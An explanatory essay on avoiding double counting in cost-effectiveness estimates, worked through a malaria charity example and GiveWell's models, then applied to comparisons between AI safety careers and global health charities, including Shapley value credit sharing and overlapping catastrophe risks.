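Suppose a charity gives preventive malaria medicine to 100,000 children under five. Without the medicine, 1,000 of them would die this year, including 300 directly or indirectly because of malaria. The table shows the charity's estimate of its benefits and the values that remain after the checks below, in units where preventing a death is worth 100.

| Benefit | Who gains, and when | Charity's value | Corrected value |
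|---|---|---|---|
| 200 fewer deaths from any cause | Children under five, this year | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 150 fewer indirect malaria deaths | Children under five, this year | 15,000 | 0 |
| Fewer bouts of malaria | Children who would have survived anyway, and their parents, this year | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Lower clinic fees | Parents, this year | 1,000 | 0 |
| Better school results | Children who would have survived anyway, at school age | 2,000 | 0 |
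| Higher adult income | Children who would have survived anyway, as adults | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| **Total** | | **48,000** | **30,000** |

The first step is to write down who gains what, and when, as in the second column. The two lines for deaths cover the same people in the same year, so they may overlap. The income line covers different people, so it doesn't repeat the value of the lives saved.

The next step is to trace each line to a final outcome, a change that people value for itself. If the charity valued better school results by the wages they lead to, the 2,000 for school results is already included in the 7,000 for adult income. The school line could stay if the charity had instead valued the pleasure of learning.

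The next step is to check what each valuation already includes. Suppose the charity asked parents what they would pay to avoid a bout of malaria from which their child would recover. Parents who pay for treatment would have included the clinic fees in their answers, so the separate line for fees counts them twice. If the government pays for treatment, the saving goes to taxpayers and the line should stay. The same check applies to illness and lost earnings, as with the anaemia weights in GiveWell's model of fortified rice.

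Another check is to imagine that one benefit didn't occur and ask whether the figure for another should change. If the medicine prevented no indirect deaths, the figure of 200 would be lower, because it comes from a trial that counted deaths from any cause. The 200 therefore already includes the 150 indirect deaths. This check can give false alarms, because two gains can have the same cause without one number including the other. For example, adult incomes wouldn't rise if the medicine prevented no malaria, but that doesn't mean either gain is counted in the other.

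Comparing totals with a ceiling can also reveal double counting. The charity claims to prevent 350 deaths, but only 300 are linked to malaria, so its estimate must be wrong. Comparing the 350 with all 1,000 deaths would have missed the error, so it is best to use the lowest ceiling available. GiveWell noticed its problem in Lagos only because malaria deaths there came close to the total, and the same 75% increase could be too high in other places without looking impossible. According to *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023), GiveWell also caps its estimate of clean water's effect on deaths at the largest effect that is plausible from indirect evidence.

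A final check is to compare each benefit's share of the total with its share in similar programmes. Adult income makes up 15% of the charity's original total and 23% of the corrected one. In GiveWell's models of its top charities, development effects now make up about 20–30% of the total, so 15% would be a reason to check whether the estimates of the other benefits are too high.

GiveWell's own shares used to range from about 10% for a vaccination programme to about 40% for nets, a range it found implausible. The differences came from a scoring method. Guyenet's *A method for estimating adult consumption effects of interventions* scored programmes on seven measures, including weight gain, anaemia and deaths from any cause, and used the scores to estimate their effect on adult income. Including deaths in the score didn't count them twice, because a lower death rate was used only as evidence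 of a healthier childhood.

GiveWell now starts from its estimate of how malaria affects income and adjusts it for each programme. The shares are now more alike, partly because they all come from that one estimate. If it is too high, the shares could all be wrong even though they are similar.

These checks are easier on a short model. GiveWell's main model for nets had 225 lines and drew on nine other spreadsheet tabs, so two overlapping figures could be far apart. GiveWell now also publishes versions of 15 to 25 lines, which make the main benefits easier to compare. A short version can still hide an overlap if it combines several benefits in one line, so the full model is also worth checking.

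### Leaving out a real benefit

An analyst who deletes every doubtful line to avoid double counting may undercount the benefits. In the example, deleting the adult income line as well would lower the total from 30,000 to 23,000. If another charity could produce 26,000 units for the same cost, donors would then choose that charity, even though it produces less.

Subtracting an overlap twice understates the benefits. GiveWell had cut its estimate of malaria deaths in the Nigerian state of Borno by about 50% to account for preventive medicine. It later concluded that the data already reflected some of the medicine's effect, and reduced the cut to about 25%. Lives can also go uncounted when two charities each leave out those that the other would have saved.

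Models also leave out benefits to people whom a programme doesn't reach directly. *List of ways in which cost-effectiveness estimates can be misleading* (saulius, 2019) gives family, friends and carers as examples. Vaccines also protect unvaccinated children by slowing the spread of disease. Including this protection isn't double counting, because these children are not the ones who were vaccinated. GiveWell once thought it might be underestimating the benefits of vaccination by 40–100% because of such effects. After speaking to disease modellers, it now thinks these effects prevent roughly 10–25% as many deaths as vaccination prevents directly.

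A model can also include a cost but omit the matching benefit. When GiveWell assessed preventive medicine in Uganda, it included the cost of an extra monthly round but not the additional malaria that the round would prevent. This omission lowered its estimate from about 10.3 to 8.8 times the value of giving people cash.

When an analyst can't tell how much two lines overlap, the overlap is at most the value of the smaller line. Suppose parents in the example might have been thinking of their children's future earnings when they said what they would pay to avoid malaria. The illness line is worth 3,000 and the income line 7,000, so the overlap can't be more than 3,000. The true total is therefore between 27,000 and 30,000, and the charity is still a better choice than the one that produces 26,000.

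## Double counting in estimates that compare AI safety with other causes

Some donors and students choose between malaria charities and work on AI safety, which tries to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophes. The benefit of that work is a slightly lower chance of a disaster that has never happened. No trial can measure this benefit, so estimates of its value multiply a series of assumptions. Nobody appears to have published an audit of these estimates for double counting, but anyone can check the arithmetic of a particular model.

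### From a small cut in risk to a sum of money

An existential catastrophe would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of such a catastrophe. An early estimate, from 2023, multiplied one microdoom by the 8 billion people alive to get 8,000 expected lives saved. GiveWell's top charities needed roughly $5,000 to save a life, so saving 8,000 lives at that rate would cost about $40 million.

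The next step was to estimate the number of microdooms averted per career. The simplest version assumes that the field grows from 350 people to 10,000 and that the risk falls by ten percentage points, or 100,000 microdooms. That averages about 10 for each of the 9,650 newcomers. Another version, which assumes diminishing returns and a larger total reduction, gives 49.

In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) built a more detailed calculator for a student who graduates in 2029. The table multiplies the calculator's default inputs one at a time.

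| Step | Default input | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Working years before human-level AI arrives | 3.6, adjusted for inexperience | 1.7 researcher-years |
| Total work by the whole field | 15,000 researcher-years | 0.00016 of a doubling |
| Cut in risk each time total work doubles | 5% of the risk | 0.0008% of the risk |
| Probability of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | 0.06 microdooms |
| Share of the work nobody else would have done | 30% | 0.018 microdooms |
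| People at stake | 90 billion | 1,650 lives |
| Cost of saving a life through GiveWell's charities | $4,000 | $6.6 million |

Hazem reports $13.6 million for the whole career, about twice as much, so the spreadsheet must combine the inputs differently or use other values.

The 90 billion figure depends on other existential risks. Hazem assumes 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, ends humanity. That gives 3.3 billion / 0.02 = 165 billion expected future births. Hazem halves the value of the future because humanity might recover from an AI catastrophe, which leaves 82.5 billion. Adding the 8 billion people alive now gives about 90 billion.

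To match the career, a donor would have to give GiveWell's charities $5.1 million a year until human-level AI arrives. This figure includes a discount for two ways AI could reduce the benefit of donations. If AI soon ends poverty, it would have saved many of the same children anyway, and if AI kills everyone, a child saved from malaria gains only a few years of life. Hazem estimates that these possibilities reduce a donation's value to 74% of what it would otherwise be.

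In May 2026 Hazem added a correction. The 0.75% was supposed to come from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, but the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. Hazem doesn't know where the 0.75% came from, and now endorses the result only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Since the result is proportional to the probability, using 25% would raise it from $13.6 million to about $450 million.

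### Four claims to one researcher

Suppose a researcher averts 10 microdooms, saving 80,000 lives in expectation. A training programme taught her, a laboratory employed her and a donor paid her salary. If the researcher, the programme, the laboratory or the donor had been missing, the work would not have happened.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given actor. Each of the four has a counterfactual impact of 10 microdooms. Adding their claims gives 40, but the risk fell by only 10.

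Neither the 2023 estimate nor Hazem's calculator makes this mistake, because each estimates the value of a single career and doesn't add up claims from different parties. The risk is greater for a funder with many grants. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes a funder that has supported the training programme MATS, the course provider BlueDot Impact and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. One researcher could easily have used all three. If each organisation reported her career as its own impact, a funder that added up the reports would count that career three times.

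The Shapley value is a rule for sharing credit so that the shares sum to the total. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explains it by imagining that the parties arrive in a random order. Each party's share is the amount that its arrival adds, averaged over all possible orders. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, gives the formula:

Share of i = Σ [(|S| − 1)! × (|N| − |S|)! / |N|!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

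N is the set of all parties, and the sum covers every group S that includes party i. Bars around a group mean the number of parties in it, and v(S) is what group S could achieve without the other parties. An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it, so 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, and 0! is defined as 1. The first bracket is the probability that party i's arrival completes exactly the group S, and the second is what i adds to that group.

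In the example, a group achieves nothing if any of the four parties is missing, so only the full group matters. The first bracket is 3! × 0!/4! = 6/24, or a quarter. Each party's share is therefore 2.5 microdooms, and the four shares sum to 10.

Now suppose a second programme could have trained the researcher just as well. Neither programme was necessary, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, while the laboratory, the donor and the researcher still have 10 each. The Shapley value gives each programme 0.5 and each of the others 3, again totalling 10. Counterfactual impacts can even sum to zero. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who both invented calculus, so the world would still have had it if either one of them had not.

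### When each party can claim the whole benefit

The four claims of 10 microdooms can all be correct. Each is based on what would have happened if one party had stayed out and the others had responded to its absence, so there is no reason to expect the four to sum to what the group achieved. A party deciding what to do usually needs only its own figure. If the other three are ready to take part, the training programme is choosing between averting 10 microdooms and averting none. If it used its Shapley value of 2.5 instead, it might choose another project that averts only 3.

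*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* retells a rescue example that the philosopher Derek Parfit used to make this argument. Four people can save 100 lives, but only if all four take part. One of them could instead go elsewhere and save 50 people alone. If she divides the credit by four, joining seems to save only 25 lives, so she leaves, and 50 people are saved instead of 100.

The same essay considers an objection based on a case where each of the four could save 50 people alone. They would save 200 by working separately, so they should abandon the joint mission, which saves 100. But if each expects the others to join, joining looks better, because each compares the mission's 100 lives with the 50 they could save alone. Sempere uses similar cases to argue that people should maximise their Shapley value, which here would be 25 for joining and 50 for leaving.

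The answer depends on whether the others can still change their plans. If they have already committed, only one person has a choice left, and with a single actor the Shapley value equals the counterfactual impact. Treating the others as fixed therefore gives Parfit's answer. But this fits badly with Sempere's view that credit shouldn't depend on who acts first. A large funder can also rarely treat others as fixed, because they respond to what it funds.

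The more damaging mistake is to compare the whole benefit with one party's costs. Suppose four parties each spend $1 million and together avert 10 microdooms. The full cost is $400,000 per microdoom, but each party can report a cost of $100,000. A rival project that one organisation funds entirely, at $200,000 per microdoom, would then look half as cost-effective as the joint project when it is really twice as cost-effective.

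A party can leave out its partners' costs if the partners have already spent the money or would spend it anyway. If the partners would have used the money for something else, the party has to subtract the benefit of that other use. For example, if the donor would otherwise have paid for work that averts 4 microdooms, the training programme's counterfactual impact is 6 microdooms, not 10. A funder deciding whether to pay for all four parties has to count the full $4 million.

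### What the Shapley value requires

To calculate Shapley values, an evaluator has to know what every possible group of parties would have achieved, even though most of those groups never existed. Four parties form 16 groups, including the empty one, and ten form 1,024.

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, accept that the Shapley value could in principle handle projects whose benefits arrive all at once, but object that evaluators lack the information to use it. Their examples include footbinding in China, which lasted about a thousand years and ended within a generation once enough people gave it up. Nobody could have known beforehand how many people were enough, so evaluators could not have calculated the share of the benefit due to a campaign that persuaded one more family.

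The same difficulty could affect AI safety. A campaign for a new law may achieve little until the law passes, and then a great deal. Hazem assumes that each doubling of research cuts the risk by 5%. This avoids the difficulty by treating progress as smooth, but real progress might depend on a few discoveries.

The shares also depend on how the evaluator groups the parties. If the researcher's training consisted of a course and a fellowship run by different organisations, and both were necessary, there are five parties and each gets 2 microdooms instead of 2.5, even though her work hasn't changed. In a made-up example of a charity that reminds Indian families about vaccinations, Sempere finds that its cost per vaccination rises from $0.40 to $2.20 if the evaluator counts the government as ten necessary agencies instead of one.

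Funders can avoid the worst errors without this calculation by asking each grantee for the names or number of people it helped, removing duplicates, and comparing the total benefit with everyone's costs. This gives the cost of repeating the whole project, though it doesn't settle who deserves the credit.

### One catastrophe in two causes

Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3% and that of a catastrophic pandemic at 2%. Both figures include a 1% chance of a catastrophic pandemic from a virus designed with AI. Adding them gives 5%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 4%, assuming that the other scenarios don't overlap.

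The estimate for each cause can include the shared scenario, since either safer AI or better defences against pandemics might prevent it. Double counting occurs when someone adds the two totals or credits both causes with preventing the same disaster. As with bed nets and preventive medicine, the second programme can prevent only the harm that remains after the first.

When two risks are independent, adding the gains from removing each one alone understates the combined benefit, because preventing one disaster is worth more if the other doesn't happen. For example, if AI and pandemics each carry an independent 10% risk, humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Removing either risk alone raises that chance by 9 percentage points, to 90%, so the separate gains add up to 18 points. Removing both raises it by 19 points.

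Hazem's calculator covers only AI, so it doesn't add the benefits of two causes. But an AI-made pandemic could still be counted in two of its inputs, the probability of an AI catastrophe and the 2% risk from everything else. Counting it in the first would raise the estimated value of AI safety, while counting it in the second would lower that estimate by shrinking the expected future, so the errors would partly offset each other.

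In a comment under the post, Hazem considers building similar calculators for pandemics and nuclear war, but notes that people could contradict themselves across separate calculators, for example by entering a high risk from pandemics when valuing AI safety and a low one when valuing work on pandemics. A shared list that includes each disaster scenario only once would prevent both the contradiction and the double counting. The published calculator doesn't have this problem, but future models could.

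### People alive today

An estimate can count living people as lives saved and then count them again as part of humanity's future. The 2023 estimate described one microdoom as either 8,000 living people or a millionth of the entire future, and didn't add the two together.

Hazem's calculator uses a single total. Its figure of 82.5 billion covers people not yet born, so adding the 8 billion alive today counts nobody twice. But adding another 8 billion for "lives saved now" to the finished total of about 90 billion would make the result about 9% too high. In estimates with trillions of future people, the same mistake would be too small to notice.

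### Papers, hires and the risk they reduce

The remaining overlap comes from counting both a step towards safety and the safety it is meant to produce. Suppose a training programme leads to four hires, and a funder values each at $1 million because the new researchers might help prevent catastrophes. If the funder then adds $4 million for reduced existential risk, it counts the same expected benefit twice and gets $8 million instead of $4 million.

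Hazem's calculator treats researcher-years as an input to the reduction in risk and gives them no value of their own. Some models of training programmes measure only quality-adjusted research years and put no value on the reduction in risk. Neither approach double counts. The error is more likely in a scorecard that awards points for papers, hires and risk reduction and then adds them up. A paper can still earn separate points for another benefit, such as making ordinary software more reliable.

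### Including the same effects on both sides

A comparison between two estimates can be unfair even if neither double counts benefits. Hazem's calculator counts future generations for AI safety, but for a malaria charity it counts only the child the charity saves, not any children she may have. If it counted only people alive today for both causes, the AI safety career would be worth about $1.2 million instead of $13.6 million. It is uncertain whether saving a child makes the population larger in the long run, so the right adjustment is unclear, but leaving the effect out favours AI safety.

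A malaria charity also prevents illness and raises adult incomes. Comparing AI safety with it only on cost per life saved leaves out those benefits, which again makes AI safety look better.

Comparisons with cash have a similar problem. GiveWell (2026) measures programmes against a benchmark that counts only the extra consumption people get from cash, not any effect on deaths, health or the wider economy. The benchmark is about 0.003 units of value per dollar, so doubling a poor person's consumption for a year costs roughly $330.

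GiveWell used to base the benchmark on the cash programme of the charity GiveDirectly. New research led it to rate that programme at three to four times the benchmark, and in November 2025 it separated the two. The benchmark itself stayed about the same, so older ratings in multiples of "cash" remain comparable with newer ones. But a programme that scores 12 times the benchmark is only three to four times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's programme. Someone who rates AI safety against the benchmark and calls the result "times better than giving cash" exaggerates its advantage over the real programme by the same factor of three to four. (GiveWell's minimum for funding has also changed, and since May 2026 has been 6 times the benchmark.)

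The comparison also has to assign credit the same way on both sides. If an AI safety group reports its full counterfactual impact while a health charity reports only its share of the credit for joint work, the AI group will look better even if the two are equally cost-effective.

### A fourfold error beside the other uncertainties

In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities compared malaria nets and animal welfare programmes with twelve hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk, each costing $100 million. It counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years and judged nine of the projects at least possible. The table shows four of those nine and how much of their value would remain if shared credit had inflated it fourfold.

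| Programme | Years of healthy life per $1,000 | After dividing the risk projects by four |
|---|---|---|
| Least effective risk project | 13 | 3 |
| Second least effective | 47 | 12 |
| Third least effective | 88 | 22 |
| Most effective of the nine | 844 | 211 |
| Malaria nets | 19 | 19 |

The correction drops only one of the nine projects below malaria nets, and a twofold correction drops none. Before any correction, the best of the nine is estimated to be 65 times as effective as the worst, because of different guesses about how much risk the money could remove and how likely the project was to work. The animal estimates also vary widely. Campaigns to free hens from cages scored 1,132 or 73, depending on how much a hen's welfare counts.

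Estimates of the risk itself also vary widely. Hazem cites a 2023 report on a tournament in which forecasters with strong track records put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while experts put it at 3%. Samotsvety's 25% is about 66 times the 0.38% estimate, although it may not describe the same event. Hazem also found that reducing the effect of each doubling of research from 5% to 3% lowered the value of the career from $5.1 million a year to $1 million, and reports having the least confidence in this input.

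The benefit could even be negative. In a comment on the calculator, Michael Dickens argues that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. Rethink Priorities gave some of its projects a 45% chance of raising the risk if they had any effect. Their expected value was still positive, but for a donor even slightly averse to making no difference or doing harm, they were worse than doing nothing.
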